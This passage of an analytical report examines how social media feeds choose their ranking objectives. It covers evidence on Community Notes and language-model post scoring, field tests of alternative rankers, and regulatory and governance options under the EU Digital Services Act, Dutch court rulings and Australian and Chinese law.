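Twitter's researchers tested the notes on samples of its users. Wojcik and colleagues report that in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. But the researchers used this survey to pick the winning algorithm, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a fresh survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction for bridging was 26%, so its advantage in correcting beliefs may be smaller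 than it first looked. In the company's experiment on the live service, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,074 posts in spring 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a blend of posts that had spread in the same way before the note appeared but whose own proposed notes were never published.

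| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The columns differ because notes arrive late. If a note nearly halves later reposts but lowers the total by only 11.4%, about three-quarters of the reposts must have come before it. Posts whose notes failed may differ from those whose notes succeeded, but their earlier spread matched, which makes this comparison fairly convincing.

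Notes are still slow to appear. Laprevotte estimates that X publishes 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post. Of the notes that met every condition except a high enough note term, a third already had good enough ratings and only needed more of them. Many will never get enough, because raters move on. Of the older notes in this position, 44% received no further usable ratings after their first day.

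The delay also gives some protection against manipulation, as Laprevotte's own proposal shows. The proposal would publish a note as soon as the evidence for it was at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes X had already published. Replayed on X's data, the rule added 35,945 notes, which randomly sampled raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's system published. It published notes earlier than X did, by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's rule, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

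Organized groups already try to sway the ratings. In a case documented in Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors*, a note became public about three hours after somebody proposed it. The account it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its public status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the journal found at least twenty similar appeals.

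Placing viewpoints on a single line is a deeper limit. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X uses one dimension to avoid overfitting, or fitting noise in the data. In the pilot, a second dimension barely improved the predictions. One dimension may suit American party politics, but the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns about countries that are also divided by religion, caste or language. If the algorithm picks up the wrong division, a misleading note about a minority could pass because both camps belong to the majority. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised extreme caution in such countries. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging also does nothing about false posts if nobody writes a note on them.

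Waiting 26 hours for two camps to rate a post is too slow for a feed. To use bridging in a feed, a platform has to predict both camps' approval or check the text for qualities that tend to earn it.

### Scoring posts against a stated value

Language models make this practical because they can rate a post before anyone has reacted to it. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) took tested political science measures of eight anti-democratic attitudes and turned each one into instructions for GPT-4. The model scores a post on each attitude, and the feed moves posts with high total scores down. Piccardi and colleagues later looked for the same eight attitudes in X posts.

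The researchers first tested the idea with people scoring the posts. They showed 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans a prepared political feed, arranged in one of several ways. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, moving the worst posts down reduced hostility to the other party by 0.25 SD, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20 SD. Participants engaged as much as before and rated the experience no worse. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 with the human scores, and a further experiment, which used GPT-4's scores and had 558 participants, again found an effect of 0.25 SD.

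These effects are far larger than any found on a live feed, probably because every participant read a short, entirely political feed and answered questions about it soon afterwards.

Ghasemian and colleagues tested what happens when a language model reorders YouTube's suggestions. They divided the viewing histories of 97 Americans into 9,848 short sessions and gave three models the 30 videos YouTube had suggested at each point. When instructed only to match the user's history, the models chose more relevant videos than YouTube had. They also narrowed the range of political views, and two of the three moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before.

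The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme content. All three models now ranked much less of this content near the top. Relevance fell compared with the first instruction but stayed above that of YouTube's own ranking. These results are encouraging, but no user saw the new rankings. The researchers instead measured relevance by similarity to the video the person watched next, so they couldn't tell whether people would watch less. The category "problematic" is also vague. Two trained annotators agreed only moderately (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and humans ultimately judged that 38% of the videos flagged by the automated labels were not problematic.

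### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent field test so far, compared several of these ideas directly. The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. The analysis covers 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the algorithms or to a control group with the normal feeds.

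| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, identity attacks and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
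| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Taken together, the rankers reduced polarization by 0.027 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would reverse about two and a half years of its growth in the United States. Part of this change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement. The rankers had no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

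Engagement changed little. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so X's own ranking apparently wasn't maximizing the time people spent there. Only Diverse Approval, the ranker closest in spirit to Community Notes, reduced time on X.

Users also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD overall and by more with Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both added posts from strangers to the feed, which may have displaced posts people valued. Downranking toxic posts while raising constructive ones lowered polarization without significantly worsening reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

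The researchers registered the main comparison in advance, and all five estimates point the same way, which supports the result. But they tested ten main outcomes. If those were independent and the changes had no effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold, and the polarization result is only just below it. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out differed between groups, though people who keep such an extension for months may be unusual. The extension also didn't change feeds on phones, so changing the whole feed could have a larger effect.

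### How a new objective goes wrong

Any measure that decides who gets attention gives people a reason to game it. Creators who know that a feed rewards reasoned language can write "I'm curious why" in front of an insult. A measure can also fail without anyone gaming it. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance, but dropped their nuance detector after finding that it mostly measured comment length. Users would have learned to write longer comments if the detector had gone live on a whole platform.

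Survey answers have a different weakness, because few people give them and those who do may not be representative. Suppose that 600 of a video's 1,000 viewers liked it and 400 didn't, but that 1% of the first group and 3% of the second answer the survey. The platform gets 6 good ratings and 12 bad ones, and a model trained on them would estimate that a third of viewers liked the video, when 60% did. Reweighting can correct for differences the platform knows about, such as age, but not for ones it can't observe, such as how annoyed a viewer was.

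Good aims can also conflict. Add News made people less polarized but their feeds less pleasant. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences were less angry, but showed people less criticism of their own side. Whoever sets the ranking weights decides how much of one aim to give up for another, whether or not anybody has discussed the trade-off.

The scoring model has biases of its own. Given the same instruction, one of the three models that Ghasemian and colleagues tested did not promote problematic videos. That model also refused most openly partisan requests, so the researchers suspect that safeguards built in by its developer were responsible. A platform that changed supplier could therefore change its feed's politics without changing its instructions. The models also weighed cues differently by subject, although they had not been instructed to. On abortion and immigration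 they mostly matched the topic of what someone had watched, but on elections they matched the party.

### Whether a chosen value is paternalistic

Jia and colleagues argue that feeds already encode values implicitly, and that those values centre on individual outcomes such as time spent. This seems right. Facebook decided, without asking its users, that a substantial comment was worth thirty likes. Many people will object that a company has no business deciding that its users should be less hostile, more curious or better informed. The usual reply is that ranking by engagement is also a choice.

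The reply shows that there is no neutral ranking to go back to, but not that any particular value belongs in the feed. It also leaves out a difference between ranking by engagement and ranking by a chosen value. An engagement feed responds, however badly, to what each person does, so someone who never lingers on politics will see less of it. A score for anti-democratic attitudes applies one standard to everybody, including people who reject it, on the subject where they have most reason to distrust the company. Most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which is convenient in an experiment but would be rather alarming in a permanent feature.

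The objection applies least to survey-based ranking, because it relies on the user's own judgement. Bridging relies on the judgement of other users, including opponents. Scoring against a stated value relies on the judgement of whoever wrote the definition, so it needs the strongest justification: a published definition, a reason that people across parties could accept, and perhaps a way for users to switch the scoring off.

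### A test protocol

A platform that adds a survey-based term to its ranking should keep a random group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old ranking for at least a year after everyone else has moved, as Twitter did when it introduced ranking in 2016. This holdout group is only useful if its ranking stays fixed. Meta's emergency changes in 2020 altered the baseline halfway through an experiment, so the platform should log every change that reaches either group. Where it can, it should also move some whole regions to the new ranking and leave others on the old one, because comparing scattered individuals misses effects that spread between friends or change what creators post.

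Before the test starts, the platform should publish the outcomes it will measure and name one as decisive. That outcome shouldn't be the survey question the model was trained on, since the training will almost certainly improve those answers. A different question, asked weeks later, about whether time on the app was well spent would be less likely to improve just because of the training. The other outcomes should include hostility between parties, time spent, the share of views going to the top 1% of creators, and separate results for groups such as teenagers, since an average could hide their losses.

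The plan also needs a sample large enough to detect effects of the size that feeds actually have. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 SD, a simple comparison needs about 17,000 answers from each group. If 2% of people answer, the platform has to ask nearly 900,000 people in each group, which only the operator can easily do. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how outsiders can run smaller tests with a browser extension, which are a useful check on the operator's results.

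A test of a new ranking has to continue after the novelty wears off. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust, so six months is a sensible minimum for users. Creators probably take longer because they first have to work out what the new ranking rewards, which is another reason to keep the holdout for a year.

The platform should decide in advance what would end the test early, such as reports of self-harm content rising above a stated level. Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each check brings it back to 5%, though a platform might reasonably accept more false alarms for severe harms. The platform should also state how much engagement it is prepared to lose, because otherwise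 any loss can become a reason to return to the old objective.

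## Deciding who may set the objective

A test plan can state how much engagement a platform will give up for a less hostile feed, but somebody has to choose the figure. Today, the companies that run the large platforms choose it. Users could instead choose for their own feeds, or leave the choice to competing outside services. A group of randomly chosen citizens could set the priorities, or a government could write them into law. These arrangements overlap in practice. EU law requires large platforms to offer users a choice of feed, but a campaign group had to sue Meta before Facebook and Instagram would save users' choices.

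### The firm

Carroll and colleagues note that platforms typically set ranking weights by testing different versions of the feed on random groups of users. Executives decide which results count as an improvement. The firm is well placed to do this work because it holds all the data, can run experiments on millions of people and can undo a mistake within hours.

Facebook eventually stopped counting angry-face reactions when ranking posts, because they had helped to spread misinformation, but Mark Zuckerberg resisted extending another safety change if it would substantially reduce engagement. Users had no say in either decision, and few probably knew about them.

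The main problem is that the person who profits from engagement also decides when there is too much of it. The threat of losing users is a weak check, because people rarely leave over changes they can't see. Meta has accepted one outside check, the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. The board's advice on wider policy, which would include ranking, is not binding.

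### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using data about a person to predict their interests or behaviour. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several versions to let users switch between them easily, and Article 25 bans manipulative designs, often called dark patterns. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) interprets Article 38 as also covering personalised advertisements, because recommender systems select those too.

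A feed without profiling need not be chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. Someone who turns profiling off therefore still sees a feed ranked for an objective the firm chose. Ranking by popularity may also spread attention much less evenly than a chronological feed, as it did in Morini and colleagues' simulation.

The firm also designs the setting that turns personalisation off. *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, gives LinkedIn full marks because users can turn personalisation off for one visit or permanently. Instagram brought back a chronological feed in 2022, but users had to select it again each time.

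The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this in September 2025, shortly before a national election. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice of feed easy to find and to keep a user's choice when they move around the app or close and reopen it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that having to choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue". The court also did not accept that tapping on another section of Instagram amounts to asking for profiling again. It treated the automatic return to a profiled feed as a dark pattern, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

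The court gave Meta two weeks to comply. Meta said the work would take six to twelve months, and the appeal court suspended the order until 31 December. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, ten weeks after the election, but about 4% of users did not get them until mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). By then Meta had withdrawn its more fundamental objections, which it plans to raise in full proceedings, and mainly disputed whether the case was urgent. The judges ruled against Bits of Freedom on a smaller point because they thought the arrow that opens the feed menu on Instagram's iPhone app was clear enough.

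The order carries a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance. The appeal court raised the cap on these payments from €5 million to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta would reach the new cap after 100 days, and €10 million is about half an hour of its worldwide revenue in 2025. A firm that expected to lose more than that from people switching feeds could pay the penalties rather than comply.

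Dutch users of Instagram and Facebook can now choose between "For you" and "Following", which shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. Bits of Freedom's *Finally the ability to choose on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) confirms that the apps save the choice. The court order does not protect users in other EU countries. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. Meta argues that the European Commission should settle the matter, but as of July 2026 the Commission had not said what counts as an adequate switch.

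### Whether people change the default

The right to switch to a feed without profiling achieves little if nobody uses it. Uptake in the EU has been "modest", according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, which gives no figure. The Commission apparently has no figure either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research that would show, among other things, how often users make the switch.

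The best available figure comes from X, where 24% of the users in Gauthier and colleagues' sample said they used the chronological feed instead of the default. X's switch is easy to find, as a tab at the top of the screen. But the sample consisted of American volunteers in a paid study who reported their own habits, so the share among all users could be quite different.

People also say they want less profiling than their settings suggest. In a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, published by the campaign group People v. Big Tech, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling by default and 9% were opposed. Campaign groups commissioned the poll, and respondents could agree with the proposal without actually giving up a personalised feed, which may be a considerable loss.

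Uptake depends heavily on how a platform offers the choice. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, 89% of participants used an optional limit-setting tool that the researchers had helped them set up. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask people before tracking them. Most analytics firms estimated that fewer than half agreed, although few people had looked for the old opt-out. Low uptake of a hard-to-find setting is therefore weak evidence that people are content with the default.

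On 25 November 2026, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which includes a plan called "My Feed, My Way". Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose between personalised recommendations and a default feed from the friends and creators they follow. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but not how the platform orders them. The act does not itself add controls to any app, but lets the communications minister specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work.

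According to Rintoul's *Social media laws*, the minister said ranking would not become opt-in, so people who ignore the prompt will probably keep the ranked feed. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that most experts would have preferred the opposite default.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argues that switching away from a ranked feed makes people worse off. He told Australian reporters that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50%, satisfaction drops sharply, and brands and publishers fill the chronological feed because they post the most. Social Media Today quoted him earlier as saying that each time Instagram had tested a feed of only followed accounts, people used the app less and less and reported being less happy with it. He said their friends then received fewer likes and messages, and used the app less too.

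The fall in engagement is weak evidence, because reducing compulsive use is part of the law's purpose. The fall in satisfaction is a better argument, and it roughly fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter users liked ranked posts slightly more overall. But Instagram has not published the tests, and Mosseri also mentioned a group of people who were happy with the change. An average across everyone in a test is a poor guide to how well the feed suits people who would choose it.

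Individual choice has limits that better prompts can't remove. Someone who opts out alone still sees what friends with ranked feeds pass on, and creators keep writing for the ranking most people see. If three-quarters of users stay on the default, whoever sets it still makes the most important decision.

### Topic controls and requests in plain language

Several platforms now let users adjust ranking, which gives them finer control than switching it off. In 2025, TikTok added sliders for seeing more or less of broad subjects such as sport or travel. In December 2025, Instagram began showing American users an editable list of the topics it infers they like, which applied first to its short videos. On Threads, also owned by Meta, users can write a post addressed to "Dear Algo" with a request that affects their feed for three days.

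Such controls change the system's model of the user but don't reveal the ranking weights, and a user can't use a topic slider to ask for football content without insults. Carroll and colleagues note that people rarely use the existing controls and that the controls often don't work, as the Mozilla Foundation found on YouTube.

Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec to accept any request in ordinary words, such as "never recommend me war movies". The obvious method is to have a language model judge every item against the request, but a pool of a million items would then need a million judgements each time somebody typed a sentence. CTRL-Rec makes the expensive judgements in advance. A language model first invents requests that real users might make, and another scores how well randomly chosen films match them. The researchers used 220,000 such examples to train two smaller models whose outputs,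 multiplied together, approximate the score:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

Here u is the user, i the item and r the request. The system can compute g for every item beforehand, so a new request only requires computing f once. X uses the same two-tower design to search for posts. The design lets the request affect which items become candidates, whereas reranking can only reorder items the platform has already picked.

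In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, CTRL-Rec gave people a greater sense of control and more satisfaction with their recommendations than traditional controls did, without reducing engagement. The result is promising, but 19 film enthusiasts are a small and unusual group. A social media feed would be a harder test because posts, unlike films, compete for replies.

The firm still controls w, the weight on the user's request. In the example of posts A and B, any weight below 0.35 would leave B on top, even though A fits the user's wishes better. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set w themselves. Otherwise, users can make requests in plain language, but the firm decides how much those requests affect the ranking.

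### Outside services that do the ranking

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed opening ranking to competition through what it called middleware, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf. In the fullest version, Facebook would supply the posts, and a newspaper, a church or a start-up would decide their order. In a lighter version, Facebook would still rank the posts, and the outside service would add labels or filters. Users could then change who ranks their feed without losing their friends and followers, the loss that makes leaving a platform so hard.

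Middleware depends on access that the platform can withdraw. Fukuyama's group therefore expected that the law would have to require platforms to grant it. Block Party, which filtered harassment on Twitter, suspended its Twitter product in 2023 after Twitter began charging heavily for data.

Bluesky was built from the start to let outside developers offer their own feeds. A developer's server reads Bluesky's public stream of posts and selects some by any rule the developer chooses. When a user opens that feed, the server returns an ordered list of post identifiers, and Bluesky's app fetches the posts and displays them. By early 2024 users had created tens of thousands of feeds, from science news to pictures of cats, which shows that outsiders will build rankers in large numbers if a platform lets them. Bluesky had about 41 million accounts by the end of 2025, but these figures don't measure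 how many people regularly use a feed that Bluesky didn't make. Bluesky's own Discover feed also has an advantage because it is already there when a new user joins.

Bluesky avoids the worst privacy problem because nearly everything on it is public. On Facebook, a service that ranks one person's feed has to read posts by friends who never agreed to share them with it. In 2021, the legal scholar Daphne Keller identified this as one of the hardest questions about middleware. The danger was already known from a Facebook personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Its data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which gained information on up to 87 million people. Running the ranker on the user's own device would prevent most such leaks but restrict the size of the model it can use. Limiting the ranker to public posts would also prevent most of them but leave out much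 of what friends share.

The cost of scoring posts with a language model depends on how many users can share the scores. If scoring a post costs a hundredth of a cent and a service scores 5,000 candidate posts a day for each user, the cost is 50 cents a day, or about $180 a year per user. That is not far below the roughly $227 that Meta earned from each Facebook user in the United States and Canada in 2023. If 100,000 people accept the same scores for the same posts, the cost per person falls below one cent a year. A shared standard such as "no insults" is therefore much cheaper to apply than a personal one, which is expensive without shortcuts like CTRL-Rec's.

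Platforms also need income. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that generative AI can extract the information a person wants without the accompanying advertising. Middleware that did this would make feeds more pleasant but remove the income that pays for hosting them. Platforms could share advertising revenue with middleware providers, but then the providers, like the platforms, would earn more when people scrolled for longer.

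Critics worry most that people would pick rankers that favor their political views, and there is some evidence for this. Ronald Robertson and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans using Google Search chose more partisan news than the search results showed them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations were on average more moderate than what people went on to watch. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. A market in rankers could well produce some very one-sided feeds.

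Fukuyama answers that middleware is meant to break up concentrated power, and that people in a free country may read partisan material if they want to. The argument about concentrated power is persuasive. A hundred biased rankers do less damage to an election than one biased ranker that everybody uses, because no single owner can move the whole electorate at once. But in making this argument, Fukuyama concedes that middleware probably won't reduce polarization, and anyone who wants to reduce it will need a different method.

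### A deliberating public

Users' individual choices can't settle how a shared system should treat everyone. A citizens' assembly tries to settle such questions by randomly selecting people to match the population, briefing them, giving them time to debate, and asking for recommendations. In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya proposed that platforms use these assemblies for their most contested policies, since neither chief executives nor politicians have much claim to decide them alone.

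Meta has convened members of the public to deliberate on questions about its products, but it chose the subjects and none of the results bound the company. In 2022 it commissioned small pilot groups, totalling about 250 people in five countries, to discuss misleading climate content on Facebook. Later that year it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In a 2023 forum, about 1,500 people considered how AI chatbots should behave. Neither of the two large forums dealt with what the feed should maximize.

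From 2009, Facebook promised its users that a vote on changes to its site policies would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a package that included abolishing this system, and 88% of them opposed the package. Turnout was under 0.1% of roughly a billion users. A binding result needed some 300 million votes, so Facebook treated the vote as advice and abolished the system. A random sample avoids the problem of low turnout, since 500 people chosen by lot can represent a billion users better than the 670,000 who happened to vote.

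Public assemblies show that recommendations matter only when someone with power has committed to act on them. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution on abortion, the government called a referendum, and 66% voted for the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected several and weakened others.

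An assembly could decide how much time on the app is worth giving up to make the feed less hostile, and leave engineers to find weights that achieve it, since it can't reasonably choose a number like 13.5 for replies. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues went further in *WeBuildAI* (2019), on a much smaller system that matched donated food with charities in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. In tests on past donations, the result was fairer than the old allocation. So the people affected can set an objective directly, at least where they are few and agree on what the system is for.

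Whoever frames the question and selects the experts can steer an assembly, which is a serious objection to using one when the platform is paying for it. Independent organisers and published briefings reduce the danger. A platform willing to bind itself could also commit in advance to adopt the result or explain publicly why it won't.

### The state

China has gone furthest in regulating objectives by law. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover feeds, search results, rankings and the apps that assign work to couriers. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch and submit a risk assessment. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels describing their interests. Providers may not design algorithms that lead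 users into addiction or excessive spending.

Much of this resembles what European and Australian campaigners want, and some of it predates the EU's version. It has also led to some disclosure. After a national campaign against narrow, repetitive feeds and other algorithmic problems began in November 2024, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published an explanation of how it ranks videos. The ranking multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a value weight, as X's does.

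The same rules also require platforms to uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy" and give approved material prominence on home pages and trending lists. In September 2025, the regulator disciplined the social media platforms Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou because celebrity gossip kept appearing high on their trending lists. It then began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up hostility or spread excessive pessimism. The maximum fine under the 2022 rules is only 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but the government can also suspend an app. In 2018, it suspended several ByteDance apps and closed one permanently. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly for content that conflicted with "socialist core values" and promised to hire thousands more reviewers.

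China's experience shows that governments can regulate recommender objectives despite their technical complexity. It also shows that taking control from firms doesn't necessarily give it to users. Chinese users can switch off profiling, but they can't choose a feed that isn't shaped by the government's priorities.

Opponents of Australia's law fear a milder form of this. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) quotes the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, who called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador objected that vague definitions of harm, combined with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The government responds in Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* that the plan is "not about giving government control, it is about giving people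 control".

Both sides are partly right, because the act contains two different duties. Requiring a platform to remember which feed someone chose gives a minister almost no way to favour a viewpoint. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm leaves much more room to do so, since somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. Courts and elections limit that power in Australia but don't effectively limit it in China. The EU's duty to assess systemic risks raises a similar worry. Governments have a stronger case for regulating who gets to choose and what firms must disclose than for specifying which opinions a feed should raise or lower.

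No single party meets every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the decision. The law can require platforms to save users' feed choices and give outside rankers access, and users can take up either option. Firms can keep setting the weights for the default feed, but a randomly selected group from the public is a better judge of which trade-offs that feed should make, provided the firm has agreed beforehand to follow the group's decision.

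| Who decides | Reach | Accountability | Cost | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Every user, immediately | To its controlling owner, with weak pressure from users and advertisers | Low, since the staff and tests already exist | High, from advertising revenue and the owner's own interests |
| The user | Only people who switch, and only their own feeds | To themselves | Low to build, but the platform may lose revenue | Moderate, because the firm designs the options and can hide them |
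| Competing third parties | People who pick a provider, few so far outside Bluesky | Users can leave, but may not notice misuse of their data | Low for shared scores, high for personal ones | Moderate, since platforms can cut off access and partisans can run rankers |
| A deliberating public | Every user, if the firm or the law adopts the result | Reasons are public, but nobody can vote members out | Moderate for each assembly | Moderate, through whoever sets the question and picks the experts |
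| The state | Every user in the country | To courts and voters, where these are independent and free | Enforcement for the public and compliance for firms | Low for rules about choice, very high for rules about content |

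## Writing a regulatory duty and checking that it is met

A regulator can check in minutes whether Instagram remembers which feed a user chose, but it can take years to check whether a feed damages people's mental health and whether the platform has done enough about it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives most of that work to very large platforms, which must look for risks in their own systems, reduce them and show their evidence. The European Commission can fine platforms that do this badly, but the DSA doesn't tell them what their systems should maximize.

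### The duties in the Digital Services Act

Article 27 covers all online platforms except those run by small firms. A platform must state in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters its recommender systems use. It must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't have to publish numbers. In 2020, TikTok said that a viewer finishing a long video counts for more than the viewer and the video's maker being in the same country. That is about as exact as the article requires. Someone reading such terms can learn that viewing time matters, but not whether it outweighs everything else.

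The stricter duties apply only to services that the Commission lists as very large. These services must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026.

| Article | What the service must do | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching anything likely to have a critical effect on them | Whether it looked hard enough |
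| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks | Whether the steps worked |
| 37 | Pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year | Whether the auditor tested effects or only read documents |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers who qualify | Whether the data are complete |

The law's list of systemic risks covers the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health, minors and mental wellbeing. Article 34 also requires platforms to consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk.

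When the Commission suspects a breach, it asks for information, opens formal proceedings and then issues preliminary findings, which work like charges. The platform can read the file and reply. It can also offer binding commitments to change, which end the matter without a fine. Meta did this over its tools for reporting illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Otherwise the Commission can adopt a final decision and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, with daily penalties if it still doesn't comply. A ban is close to impossible because, in Peers' account, the platform essentially has to refuse to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved.

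A platform breaks Article 34 if it fails to assess a foreseeable risk properly, however large or small the resulting harm, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed harmed any particular person. This standard suits a subject where experiments on adults have found small average effects but can't rule out serious harm to a few people. It also makes a finding against a platform weaker evidence of harm than someone reading the headlines might think.

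### Two sets of findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and has worked through it in parts. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission issued findings on researchers' access to data in October 2025 and closed a part on advertising that December, when TikTok accepted binding commitments. In 2026 it dealt with addictive design in February, the accounts of minors in July and rabbit holes in November.

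The February findings concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to switch off infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted in The Journal's *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*.

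At a briefing the same day, a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026*, 2026). The figure shows that some children use the app very heavily, but not how much of that use comes from infinite scroll, the ranking or having nothing else to do. The complaint that TikTok ignored indicators is harder for the company to answer, since it already records night-time use and could easily have reported it.

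The preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 dealt with the feed's objective in more depth. The complaint, as described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, is that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform.

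Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video is harmless to most people, but hundreds in a row may not be, particularly for someone with an eating disorder. The investigators also obtained internal documents and data, but one official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

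That last remark is plausible because test accounts can show that a feed repeats a theme without revealing the weights behind it, as the independent test of TikTok in January 2026 did for mental health videos. But the Commission keeps its own testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking its results.

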